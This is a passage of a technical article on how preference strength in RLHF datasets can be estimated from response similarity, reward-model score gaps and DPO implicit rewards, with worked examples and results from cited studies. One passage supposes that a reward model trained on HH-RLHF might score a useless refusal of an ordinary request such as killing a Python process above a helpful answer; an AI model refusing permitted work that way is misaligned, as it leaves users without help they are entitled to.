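| First response | Second response | Edit similarity | Word overlap | Likely preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is safe to take these two medicines together | It is unsafe to take these two medicines together | 0.89 | 0.80 | Strong |
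| Take the pill after food, not before | Take the pill before food, not after | 0.71 | 1.00 | Strong, if the timing matters |
| Do not mix these drugs | Never combine the two medicines | 0 | 0 | Weak |

The two responses give opposite advice in each of the first two pairs, which look like near-ties, and the same advice in the third, which looks like the strongest preference in the table.

Embeddings should handle the third pair better, since they can recognize paraphrases, but they don't reliably detect reversals. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) gives the example of a statement that something "should be legal" because religion has no place in politics. Changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no" to "a" reverses the position, but the altered statement had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the original, higher than the 0.82 for a paraphrase that kept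 the position.

Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o write 875 such sets from statements by participants in online deliberations. Each set had an original, a reversal in similar words and a restatement in different words. The best of four standard embedding models placed the restatement closer to the original than the reversal was in 48.3% of sets, and the others did so in 26.7%, 8.2% and 6.3%. With ordinary statements from the same platforms, the four models picked the statement the participant preferred 58% to 65% of the time.

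These tests compare a person's own statement with statements they might endorse, not two responses to a prompt. GPT-4o also wrote the sets to fool a measure that relies on wording, so the failure rates don't carry over to an ordinary preference dataset. But the tests show that two texts can have a high cosine similarity and opposite meanings.

Retraining an embedding model on sets like these put the example in the right order, but only narrowly (0.81 against 0.79). A version fitted to participants' votes on the topic separated the two clearly (0.99 against −0.74), but it had learned from preferences, as a reward model does.

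The opposite failure occurs in creative writing. Two poems about a lighthouse may share few words beyond "the" and "light", and readers may still find them equally good, but all the word-based measures would put this pair far from a tie.

In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of the queries in 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where users can declare a draw. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective ones. They suggest that both models answered these queries correctly, often with the same answer. That would support similarity as a proxy for weak preference, but they didn't measure how similar the answers were.

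The most subjective queries, on the other hand, produced more wins and losses than draws would predict, so people do pick a favorite when comparing poems, for example. But readers might disagree about which is better, and a pair that splits them evenly is a tie under Bradley–Terry, however strong each reader's preference is.

Similar responses can differ only slightly, but a slight difference can still matter a lot. A researcher who uses similarity to find weak preferences should at least check which words changed. If they include a negation, a number, a unit or a name, she has no good reason to call the preference weak.

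### Similarity across preference datasets

An early study, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024), compared whole datasets by computing the cosine similarity between the two responses in each pair, using embeddings from a small model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2. HH-RLHF had many more pairs with similar responses than UltraFeedback. This makes sense because HH-RLHF's responses come from closely related language models, while UltraFeedback's come from a wider range.

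Another experiment by Shen and colleagues also suggests that HH-RLHF has more weak pairs than UltraFeedback. When they flipped labels at random, the predictions of reward models trained on HH-RLHF moved faster towards 50% than those of models trained on UltraFeedback, which they took as a possible sign that HH-RLHF's labels were noisier to begin with. But the two datasets also differ in their prompts and in who judged the responses, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of similarity.

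Shen and colleagues also tested whether dissimilar pairs make better training data. They labelled pairs with a similarity below 0.8 "high information" and compared reward models trained on them with models trained on random samples of the same size. The dissimilar pairs often gave better accuracy for the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference for models with a billion parameters or more.

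The result for the larger models has at least two possible explanations. Similarity may have failed to identify the weak pairs, or it may have identified them and the larger models handled them anyway. Without measured preference strengths, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Even a clear benefit from dropping similar pairs wouldn't prove that they were weak, because similar pairs can cause a separate problem in DPO. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which covers a Polish language model, explains that DPO's loss depends only on the responses' relative probabilities, so training can make both less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. This happens especially when the two responses differ very little. Bielik's developers used a variant called DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference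 model. The safe/unsafe pair could have this problem even though it is a strong pair.

### Do people judge distinguishable outputs more consistently?

Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, tested a version of the idea on human raters. Their measure, separability, estimates how easy it is to tell two models apart on a given prompt. They sample five responses from each model and compute three averages: the similarity among model A's responses, the similarity among model B's, and the similarity between A's and B's. Then:

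separability = (higher of the two within-model similarities) − (similarity between the models)

If A's responses have an average similarity of 0.8 with one another, B's have 0.6, and the average between the models is 0.5, then separability is 0.3. If all three averages are 0.5, separability is zero. The two responses in a pair may still look quite different, but each model's responses differ from one another just as much, so the difference isn't characteristic of either model.

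For the human study, Ghosh and colleagues used summaries of news articles and chat dialogues. They chose four combinations of models and datasets, with average separability ranging from about 0.2 to 0.7, and took 50 source texts for each. Three raters judged every text, giving 600 sets of ratings. In each set, one rater compared five pairs of summaries from the same two models and could declare ties. Ghosh and colleagues called a set inconsistent if the rater chose model A in one pair and model B in another.

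Most sets were inconsistent at a separability of 0.2 or less. At around 0.4, fewer than half of the sets in every combination were inconsistent. Three automated raters built on language models showed much the same trend, except that their ratings for two similar models, Vicuna and Mistral, stayed inconsistent even at higher separability.

This is decent evidence that people judge hard-to-distinguish outputs less reliably, but it doesn't show that the similarity of two responses measures how strongly a rater prefers one of them. Each of the five comparisons used different summaries. A rater may have switched from A to B because A's second summary contained a serious error, in which case both of her preferences could have been strong. A rater who slightly preferred the same model every time would have counted as perfectly consistent.

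Similarity also didn't account for all of the variation in consistency. Raters were more consistent when comparing GPT-3.5 with FLAN-T5, an older kind of model, than when comparing the other pairs of models, even at low separability. The automated raters chose GPT-3.5 every time. GPT-3.5 was probably just better, and separability doesn't show which output is better, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge.

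Length matters here too. The study's default similarity measure compares embeddings of individual words and then applies a length penalty, exp(1 − longer length / shorter length). For responses of 100 and 80 words the penalty is 0.78, and for 200 and 100 words it is 0.37. This makes similarity depend more on length, although Ghosh and colleagues call it a length adjustment. They also found that large length differences contributed to the high separability of some examples on two other benchmarks, where the prompts set no length limit. Computing separability also requires several responses from each model, but a dataset such as HH-RLHF has only two per prompt.

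### Dividing the reward gap by the distance

Huang and Goyal start from the observation that two responses can differ in ways that a developer wants a model to learn, such as accuracy, and in ways that she doesn't, such as tone. They use the reward gap to estimate the wanted difference and two distance measures to estimate the total. Their distance-calibrated reward margin, or DCRM, divides one by the other:

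DCRM = (σ(reward gap) − 0.5) / (edit distance + log-probability difference + 1)

The logistic function σ keeps large reward gaps from dominating, and subtracting 0.5 makes the numerator zero for a tie. A pair with a reward gap of 2, an edit distance of 9 tokens and a log-probability difference of 10 has a DCRM of 0.381/20, or 0.019. DCRM falls to 0.0013 if the reward gap stays the same but the edit distance is 250 and the log-probability difference is 49.

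At a given reward gap, a more similar pair has a higher DCRM, because less of the difference is presumably irrelevant. This is the opposite of using similarity as a proxy for weak preference. But DCRM doesn't measure preference strength, since a pair with a gap of only 0.2, one edit and a log-probability difference of 1 has a DCRM of 0.017, almost the same as the first pair's.

To test DCRM, Huang and Goyal built several datasets from the same 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained models on them with DPO. In three datasets, one model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the responses with the highest and lowest rewards became the pair. In the other two, Gemma 2 and Mistral each wrote one response. The length-corrected win rates below are from AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. They are for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which won 12.6% before this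 training.

| Who wrote the responses | Edit distance | Log-probability difference | Reward gap | DCRM (rescaled) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 itself | 427 | 32 | 0.028 | 4.54 | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 370 | 92 | 0.017 | 2.87 | 15.9% |
| Mistral | 526 | 159 | 0.021 | 1.59 | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 and Mistral, reward model picks the winner | 542 | 226 | 0.020 | 1.13 | 14.1% |
| Gemma 2 and Mistral, Gemma 2 always wins | 542 | 226 | 0.010 | 0.43 | 13.3% |

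DCRM and the win rate put the five datasets in the same order. But earlier work had found that models learn well from their own responses, so DCRM may not be needed to explain the first row. A smaller Llama 3.2 model had a higher win rate when trained on Gemma 2's responses than on its own (24.6% against 22.8%), although the DCRM for Gemma 2's responses was less than half as large.

The last two rows contain exactly the same texts, so no similarity measure could distinguish these two datasets. Always choosing Gemma 2 reverses the reward model's choice in roughly 30% of pairs, which halves the average reward gap but leaves both distances unchanged.

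Across all the datasets tested, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval. The correlations for its parts were −0.55 for the log-probability difference, −0.51 for edit distance and 0.43 for the reward gap, so the combined measure did only slightly better than the log-probability difference alone. On two other benchmarks, DCRM's correlations were 0.49 and 0.20.

The negative correlations mean that datasets with more similar responses tended to give better results. If similar pairs were mostly weak and weak pairs taught models little, the correlations should have been positive. Huang and Goyal argue that this happened because many differences between responses are distractions. They had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences in each of 200 pairs per dataset. Even in the dataset that Llama 2 wrote itself, only 42% of these differences were relevant and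 favored the chosen response.

The formula doesn't normalize either distance for length, so long responses tend to lower DCRM whatever their quality. Huang and Goyal also add the two distances without rescaling them, reasoning that their sizes are similar. But in the table, edit distance is 2.4 to 13 times as large as the other distance, so it makes up most of the denominator.

They then used DCRM to choose the highest-scoring pair from the responses available for each prompt. The Llama 2 model's win rate barely changed with its own responses (22.36% to 22.41%) but rose from 15.5% to 17.4% with Mistral's. With Gemma 2 responses against Mistral's, it rose from 14.1% to 16.8%, though choosing by reward gap alone already reached 16.2%. Llama 3.2's win rate rose from 20.0% to 21.7% with reward gap alone and to 24.5% with DCRM, so adding distance helped that model more.

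Huang and Goyal also tested the formula with parts removed, using Llama 2's own responses. Without edit distance, the win rate rose to 24.0%, but the score on Arena-Hard, another benchmark, fell from 16.1% to 14.6%. Without the reward gap, the method picked the most similar responses to each prompt, and the win rate dropped to 14.8%, not far above the untrained model's 12.6%. The closest pairs presumably differed little in quality. Very similar responses to the same prompt may well be weak pairs on average, even though the safe/unsafe pair would be among them.

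## What does the score gap of a trained reward model measure?

The reward gap is the proxy closest to the Bradley–Terry definition of preference strength. Many researchers therefore take it as given, as Huang and Goyal do in the numerator of their formula. But a reward model is trained on the same kind of one-vote labels, which don't record preference strength, and some of what affects its gaps has little to do with strength.

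### Ten reward models and one average

The best-known attempt to measure strength this way dates from early 2024. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF. (This is a different team from the one behind HelpSteer2-Preference.) All ten started from the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and learned from the same pairs, and only the order of the pairs differed. Each model m then scored both responses in every pair i:

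d(i, m) = r_m(chosen) − r_m(rejected)

The researchers summarized the ten gaps by their mean and standard deviation:

mean(i) = (1/10) · Σ d(i, m)

SD(i) = √[(1/10) · Σ (d(i, m) − mean(i))²]

The mean is their estimate of preference strength. The standard deviation shows how much that estimate changes from one training run to the next. They give three pairs as examples:

| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected | Mean | SD |
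|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | "That's a tough one." | Nearly 100 words of sensible study advice | −5.86 | 0.75 |
| Help with an outdoor running routine | "What kind of running are you interested in?" | A similar question about the program the user has in mind | 0.0027 | 0.22 |
| A singer's home address | "No. That would be illegal and unethical." | An address, with a warning that it may be out of date | 9.16 | 0.99 |

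All three means make sense. The label on the study pair looks like a mistake, the running pair is close to a tie, and the refusal is clearly better than the answer with the address. Length can't explain all three results, because the seven-word refusal beat an answer of more than thirty words.

The sizes of the gaps are harder to believe. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap of 9.16 means that only about one annotator in 9,500 would choose the address, and a gap of −5.86 means that only about one in 350 would give the study pair its recorded label. Yet Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, a figure that Wang and colleagues cite.

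### What the averages predicted

About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative mean, so the models on average scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on the opposite label. A 2024 follow-up by the same researchers, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, found negative means in only about 15% of pairs from a dataset of summaries.

As a check on the estimates, GPT-4 judged a validation set of HH-RLHF pairs that the reward models had not trained on. The pairs were sorted by mean gap and split into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label in 95.6% of the top group, 54.4% of the group nearest zero and 16.4% of the bottom group. GPT-4's judgements matched human ones 91% of the time, and humans matched each other 93% of the time.

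This is good evidence that the gap can sort labels by how likely they are to be right. It is weaker evidence about strength, because a response that is better only because one typo was corrected would also win nearly every time. The validation set held a tenth of roughly 170,000 pairs, so the top and bottom groups each cover only about 3% of it.

Wang and colleagues also sorted the training pairs by mean gap, cut them into tenths and trained a new reward model on each tenth. The two lowest tenths produced models that did worse than guessing on the validation set, and the next two produced models at about 50%. The other six all helped, but the top tenth was not the best. The model trained on it showed a quick drop in training loss while its validation loss rose, which suggests overfitting. If the preferred response in many of those pairs is a refusal of a plainly harmful request, a model could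 fit them by learning to score refusals higher, and it would learn little else.

When the researchers flipped the labels in the lowest fifth, training on those pairs worked about as well as training on normal data. They conclude that the original labels were incorrect. Many of them probably were, but the experiment would give the same result if nobody had made a mistake. Suppose 70% of annotators like detailed answers and 30% like brief ones. The ten models learn the majority taste, so the votes for brief answers end up at the bottom of the ranking. A model trained only on those votes learns to favor brevity and does badly on a validation set where most votes went to detail. Flipping the labels raises the score because it replaces the minority's taste with the majority's.

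Ordinary disagreement could account for the size of the negative group. If two annotators choose independently, and each picks the more popular response with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this to 0.63 gives a p of about 0.755, so roughly a quarter of the labels would go to the less popular response even if no annotator made a mistake. The calculation is rough, since researchers and crowd workers may have different tastes, but it shows why it is risky to conclude from the result that a quarter of HH-RLHF is mislabelled.

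### Why the ten models differ most at the extremes

When Wang and colleagues plotted the standard deviation against the mean gap, the curve was flat in the middle and rose at both ends. They suggest that wrong labels at the low end conflict with the rest of the data, and that training runs differ in how closely they fit those labels. They suspect that pairs at the high end contain simple patterns that models learn in a fragile way.

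Slight differences in scale between the runs could also explain the U. If one run makes every gap 10% larger than another, the two will be 0.9 apart on a gap of 9 and will agree exactly on a gap of zero. The examples fit this fairly well, since the standard deviation is 13% of the mean's absolute value for the study pair and 11% for the address pair. Ten models that ranked every pair identically could therefore still produce a U. Dividing each model's gaps by their overall spread before computing the standard deviation would remove the differences in scale and show how much of the U remains.

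A large standard deviation doesn't mean that the models ranked the two responses differently. The address pair has the largest standard deviation of the three pairs, but its mean gap is about nine standard deviations above zero. The running pair has the smallest, and its mean gap is so close to zero that the ten models probably didn't all score the same response higher.

### What else goes into a gap

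If a reward model cannot distinguish between the pairs in a set, it gives them all the same score gap. The best-fitting gap is then the log-odds of their labels (the logarithm of the ratio of votes for the two sides), as it was for repeated votes on a single pair.

A small gap can mean that people hardly care which response they get or that the model can't tell which one is better. Suppose one response says that 91 is prime and the other says that it isn't. Anyone who notices that 91 = 7 × 13 will choose the second, so the preference is strong. But a reward model that can't factor numbers may pick the right answer in such pairs only 55% of the time. The gap that best fits that rate is 0.2, the same as for a pair that people find nearly tied. The model could even be perfectly calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match how often its predictions come true.

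Label errors shrink the gap too. If an annotator would choose the better response 95% of the time but a tenth of all labels flip at random, that response wins 86% of the labels, and the gap that best fits them falls from 2.94 to 1.82. With a 10% error rate, no gap should exceed log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, and with a 1% error rate, none should exceed 4.6. The address pair's gap of 9.16 is far above both limits, so either labels for pairs like it are almost never wrong or the models are overconfident.

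The score gap probably measures overconfidence, at least in part. Wang and colleagues saw nearly all of the predicted probabilities move towards 0 or 1 as training went on, even though accuracy on the validation set had stopped improving. The size of a gap therefore depends partly on when training stopped.

The score gap also reflects the model's biases, of which length bias is the best documented. A model trained on HH-RLHF could plausibly also be biased toward refusals. After training on thousands of pairs in which a refusal beat a harmful answer, it might score a useless refusal of "How do I kill a Python process?" far above a helpful answer.

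Score gaps become less trustworthy on unfamiliar text, but they don't necessarily get smaller. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback pairs. The models trained on HH-RLHF and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, had fairly large gaps but were less accurate than the model trained on SHP, whose comparisons connected better with the test pairs. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so accuracy here measures agreement with that model rather than with people.

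### When a model scores its own training labels

Most researchers who use reward gaps want to learn about a particular dataset, and the obvious model to use is one trained on that dataset. This is circular, because training on each pair's label has already pushed the model's gap for that pair toward agreeing with the label.

Suppose the rest of the data implies a gap of 0.2 in favor of response A, and training on the pair adds 0.5 in favor of whichever response the annotator chose. The resulting gap is 0.7 for A if she chose A, and 0.3 for B if she chose B. Both gaps appear to confirm her choice, but neither is close to the true 0.2.

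A badly wrong label is easier to catch. If the rest of the data implies a gap of 3 for A and the pair is labeled B, the gap for B is still −2.5 after the push, which is presumably why the study pair stood out. But the push grows each time the model trains on the pair again, so with enough passes through the data even that label would get a positive gap. In the follow-up by Wang and colleagues, an ordinary reward model's accuracy peaked at about 4,500 steps, near the end of the first pass, and then declined on all three validation sets.

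This also limits what the GPT-4 check can support. It tested gaps on validation pairs, which the models had not been trained on, but the researchers later relabeled training pairs, where circularity applies.

### Scoring pairs the model hasn't seen

The most direct fix is cross-fitting. A researcher splits the data into, say, five folds, trains a reward model on four of them and scores the pairs in the fifth, then repeats this until every pair has a score from a model that wasn't trained on its label. The split should be by prompt or conversation, because otherwise a near-copy of a pair could end up in the training folds.

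*PAVE* (2026), a robotics paper, gives the clearest recent measurement of the benefit. It labels training episodes using critics, which are models that predict how well a robot's attempt will turn out. On held-out episodes, two-fold cross-fitting lowered the average error from 0.054 to 0.048 and the calibration error from 0.039 to 0.025, compared with a critic that had trained on the episodes it labelled. Five folds improved both figures by only another 0.001. The two-fold and in-sample critics agreed on only 76% of the episodes that at least one of them had marked as positive. A reward model for text may behave differently, but the error has the same source, which is scoring data the model trained on.

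Using an existing reward model takes less work than training one. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored several preference datasets with FsfairX, a public reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It also tried a Skywork reward model, which gave a similar overall distribution but larger positive gaps and more negative outliers. The paper preferred FsfairX for its steadier gaps. Steadiness is a weak reason by itself, since halving all of a model's scores would make its gaps look steadier without making them more accurate. FsfairX was also trained on several preference datasets, and if the dataset under study was one of them, the measurement is again circular because the model is scoring its own training data.

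Ensembles solve a different problem. The ten models in *Secrets of RLHF* had the same base model and the same labels, so they could easily make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, averaging ten of them leaves this share of a single model's error variance:

ρ + (1 − ρ)/10

With ρ = 0.9, averaging ten models reduces the variance by only 9% compared with using one. Training the reward models from different base models should lower ρ, though it's unclear by how much when they are all trained on the same annotators' labels.

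| Method | What it reduces | What it leaves in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ten runs of one base model | Chance effects of training order | The pair's own label, the base model's blind spots, the annotators' biases |
| Held-out folds | The influence of the pair's own label | The base model's blind spots, the annotators' biases |
| Outside reward model | The pair's own label, if the model never trained on it | That model's own biases, and its unfamiliarity with the data |
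| Several base models | Some of the blind spots | The pair's own label, the annotators' biases |

HH-RLHF is large enough to split, so held-out folds are the sensible default. Repeating the procedure with a second base model would show which gaps depend on the choice of model.

### Is a negative gap a wrong label or a wrong model?

A negative gap, even from a held-out fold, shows only that the reward model and the label disagree, not which one is wrong. In the study pair, the label is clearly wrong. In an example from *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, the reward model is at fault because it scores a wrong answer above the correct one. Searching for negative gaps would not have found that mistake, because the reward model had picked the winners in that dataset itself, which made all its gaps positive.

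The more negative the gap, the more likely the label is wrong. By GPT-4's judgement, flipping the labels of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest gaps would correct 418 and spoil 82. When the gap is near zero, flipping a label is about as likely to spoil it as to correct it. Anyone cleaning a dataset this way should have people read a sample of the negative pairs at several gap sizes before choosing a cutoff.

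In a follow-up, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of relying on the gaps anyway. They flipped the labels at the bottom of the ranking, trained a reward model on the changed data, and used it to train a language model. On harmful prompts, GPT-4 preferred this model's responses in 66 of 100 comparisons and an ordinary RLHF model's in 10. On helpfulness, each model won 20 comparisons and the rest were ties. Flipping seems to have helped mainly where HH-RLHF's labels about harm were noisy.

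They also tried a softer version, which replaces each label with a target probability, σ(mean gap). The target is 0.3% for the study pair's listed winner, 50.07% for the running pair and 99.99% for the refusal. The loss is

loss = −[σ(mean) · log σ(new gap) + (1 − σ(mean)) · log(1 − σ(new gap))]

and it is smallest when the new model's gap equals the old models' mean. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels at this stage wouldn't change the loss at all, because the mean and the new gap would both change sign. The annotator's vote now matters only through its influence on the ten earlier models, and the new model is simply learning to copy their average.

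It won 69 comparisons and lost 7 on harmful prompts, and won 24 and lost 16 on helpful ones, so the averaged gaps contain useful information. But copying them also copies any mistake the ten models share, and no human label remains to correct it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only 7-billion-parameter models and that, without clean human preference data, some of their evaluations may not be rigorous.

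### Why gaps from two models aren't comparable

The score of a single response means nothing on its own, since the training loss depends only on differences between scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends a separate calibration step for anyone who needs probabilities. In *Secrets of RLHF*, the scores of chosen and rejected responses rose together with longer training while the average difference between them hardly changed, which shows how arbitrary the individual scores are.

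Subtracting one score from the other removes any constant added to both, but not a difference in scale between models. Training a model for longer may widen its gaps. A model trained to predict ratings from 1 to 5 gives gaps in rating points, while a Bradley–Terry model gives them in log-odds. Suppose model A gives three pairs gaps of 0.5, 1 and 2, and model B gives them 1.5, 3 and 6. The order and proportions are the same, but labelling every gap below 1.2 as weak would select two pairs with model A and none with model B. In a plain average of the two, B would count three times as much as A.

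Dividing each model's gaps by their standard deviation over the same set of pairs fixes this example. Standardizing usually also subtracts the mean, which would be a mistake here. If a model's gaps have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, a pair with a gap of 0.4 would become −0.3 and look mislabelled. Dividing alone gives 0.2 and leaves zero unchanged. Models fitted on different folds need the same scaling before their gaps are pooled.

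Standardized gaps are comparable with each other but still aren't in units of human preference. For that, a researcher needs some human votes, to which she can fit a single multiplier a:

P(people choose the listed winner) = σ(a · gap)

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) does something similar for language models that act as judges, fitting a separate multiplier for each. The fit doesn't always work. One judge, Qwen3.5-27B, matched the human choice about 10 percentage points less often than its rescaled gaps predicted, at every level of confidence.

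### Do larger gaps mean stronger human preferences?

Recent work supports using the gap as a measure of confidence. *WildReward* (2026) trained a reward model on real conversations with users and rescaled its gaps into probabilities, which differed from actual accuracy by less than 3 percentage points on average. Accuracy also rose with the gap, so discarding pairs with small gaps removed the uncertain predictions. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs et al., 2026) reports a strong but imperfect correlation between a reward model's calibration and its benchmark accuracy, so more accurate models tend to have more reliable gaps, but a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee them.

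However, the prime-number pair shows that a model's confidence can differ from the strength of a preference, and few studies compare a model's scores with graded human judgements. *TrustRoboReward* (2026), another robotics study, reports rank correlations with fine-grained human ratings on 1,000 test cases. Its best model reached 0.55 when it compared two attempts and 0.42 when it scored them one at a time. The scores and ratings are therefore only loosely related, and ratings of robot attempts may not resemble preferences between chat responses.

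The most informative test on text is an older one, from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They used the individual votes behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, which has four annotators for each pair. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models on the combined labels and recorded the probability that each model gave to the response it scored higher. This probability can't fall below 50%, so it works like an absolute score gap.

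| Held-out pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 78.6% | 75.1% |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 66.3% | 67.3% |
| Annotators disagreed about the winner | 79.8% | 72.2% |
| Annotators disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 73.1% |

The models gave smaller gaps to ties than to agreed winners, as a measure of preference strength should. But their predictions for ties were still far from 50%, and on MultiPref the gaps for contested pairs were as large as those for agreed pairs. The groups contain between 69 and 298 pairs, so differences of a point or two mean little. Zhang and colleagues then tested whether small gaps could identify the contested pairs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the models scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2. Two large public reward models also scored below 0.5 on MultiPref, at 0.494 and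 0.400.

Contested pairs are also common, making up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. In the samples the researchers read, the most frequent cause was how much detail people wanted, and errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24% of cases, respectively. A researcher who flips the pairs with the largest gaps in HH-RLHF in order to corrupt clear-cut preferences may therefore be flipping many pairs on which a second annotator would have disagreed with the first.

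Training on every individual vote lowered the probabilities for both agreed and contested pairs, to 66.9% and 66.3% on MultiPref, but left the two groups just as hard to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues got better results with a reward model that predicts a spread as well as an average for each response, so it can represent an answer that some people love and others hate. It scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, with about the same accuracy at picking winners. However, training it required several graded votes on each pair, and HH-RLHF has only one ungraded vote per pair.

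## Can a language model's own probabilities replace a reward model?

A reward model takes extra training, but many researchers already have a language model trained with DPO and can compute a reward gap from its probabilities. Another measure takes less compute because it needs only the probabilities of a model that has had no preference training.

### How DPO turns probabilities into rewards

RLHF searches for a language model that earns high rewards without moving far from its reference model. A constant, β, sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. For a given reward r, the best model takes the reference model's probability for each response y to a prompt x, multiplies it by exp(r/β) and rescales:

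π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π is the trained model's probability, π_ref is the reference model's, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged this equation to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's:

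implicit reward gap = β · (log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

The DPO loss is −log σ of this gap. DPO therefore fits a Bradley–Terry model whose rewards come from probability ratios. Take an invented pair, with β = 0.1:

| Response | Tokens | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability after DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 20 | −40 | −35 | +5 |
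| Rejected | 12 | −36 | −41 | −5 |

The implicit gap is 0.1 × (5 − (−5)) = 1, so the model predicts that 73% of annotators would pick the chosen response.

The difference in implicit reward between two responses depends on how far training moved their probabilities, not on which response is now more likely. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports that in almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs where a DPO model's implicit reward favored the chosen response, the same model gave the rejected response a higher log-probability per token.

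### Using the reference model alone

Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, skip preference training and compare the reference model's average log-probability per token:

reference difference = |log π_ref(chosen) / tokens in chosen − log π_ref(rejected) / tokens in rejected|

In the invented pair, the averages are −40/20 = −2 and −36/12 = −3, so the absolute difference is 1. This doesn't show which response is more likely under the model, but Diwan and colleagues think that doesn't matter. They claim that a large difference marks a clear preference even when the wrong response is more likely.

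They checked this on UltraFeedback, treating the difference between GPT-4's two scores as the true preference strength. As they raised the minimum reference difference, the remaining pairs had larger score differences on average. Most proxies have less direct evidence than this, but it comes from one dataset with a machine judge, and an average is weak evidence about individual pairs. If the one dangerous word in the roast-chicken pair lowered the total log-probability of its 16-token answer by 4, the reference difference would be 4/16 = 0.25, and this strong pair would fall below every cutoff they tried.

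Diwan and colleagues then trained models with DPO on the pairs above a cutoff and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. Llama 3 8B scored 7.40 with all the pairs and 7.80 with 31% of them. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 7.74 to 7.88 with 57%. Mistral 7B rose from 6.96 to 7.13 with 70% but gained only 0.01 with 48%. Meng and colleagues warn that small differences on MT-Bench may be random. Diwan and colleagues also compared these subsets only with the full dataset, so a random subset of the same size might have helped too.

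### What dividing by length changes

A log-probability summed over tokens is usually higher for the shorter response. In an invented pair, the 12-token rejected response has a higher sum than the chosen one (−36 against −40), but the chosen response has the higher average per token.

SimPO (Meng et al., 2024) is a variant of DPO with no reference model. Its reward is the average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant. When Meng and colleagues used the sum instead of the average, longer chosen responses started at a disadvantage, and training had to inflate the probability of long texts to compensate. The resulting model's average log-probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.82 with response length, compared with 0.34 for normal SimPO. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model produced long, repetitive answers.

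DPO came in between, with a correlation of 0.59. It doesn't explicitly correct for length, but the reference model's log-probability also falls as a response gets longer, so taking the ratio removes part of the effect of length.

The implicit reward still depends on length because it is a sum over tokens. Suppose DPO raises the log-probability of every token in two responses by 0.05. A 200-token response gains 10 and a 100-token response gains 5, so with β = 0.1 the longer response's reward is 0.5 higher. If training instead lowers every token's log-probability by the same amount, the shorter response has the higher reward.

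In *MWPO*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the implicit gap on UltraFeedback tended to be larger when the chosen response was longer. On Orca pairs, where the chosen responses are usually the shorter ones, the gap tended to be smaller when the chosen response was longer. Training on Orca pairs shortened a model's answers by 112 tokens on average, and training on the same pairs with the labels swapped lengthened them by 115. The bias in an implicit gap therefore seems to depend heavily on the model's training data.

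Dividing by the number of tokens keeps log-probabilities from accumulating with length, but averages over fewer tokens vary more. If token log-probabilities varied independently with a standard deviation of 2, the average over 5 tokens would have a standard deviation of 0.9, and the average over 200 tokens only 0.14. Pairs with large reference differences may therefore include an unusual number of very short responses, so a researcher should check the response lengths in the pairs she keeps.

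### Small gaps as the most instructive pairs

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, August 2025) treats a small implicit reward gap as a sign that a pair is difficult and therefore worth training on. Qi, Xu and Jin computed the gaps with a public Llama 3 model already trained with DPO, kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps, and trained other models on them. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for reward models and length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates for language models trained with DPO.

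| Dataset | RewardBench: lowest gaps | Random 10% | All pairs | AlpacaEval: lowest gaps | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 0.7056 | 0.6882 | 0.7008 | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
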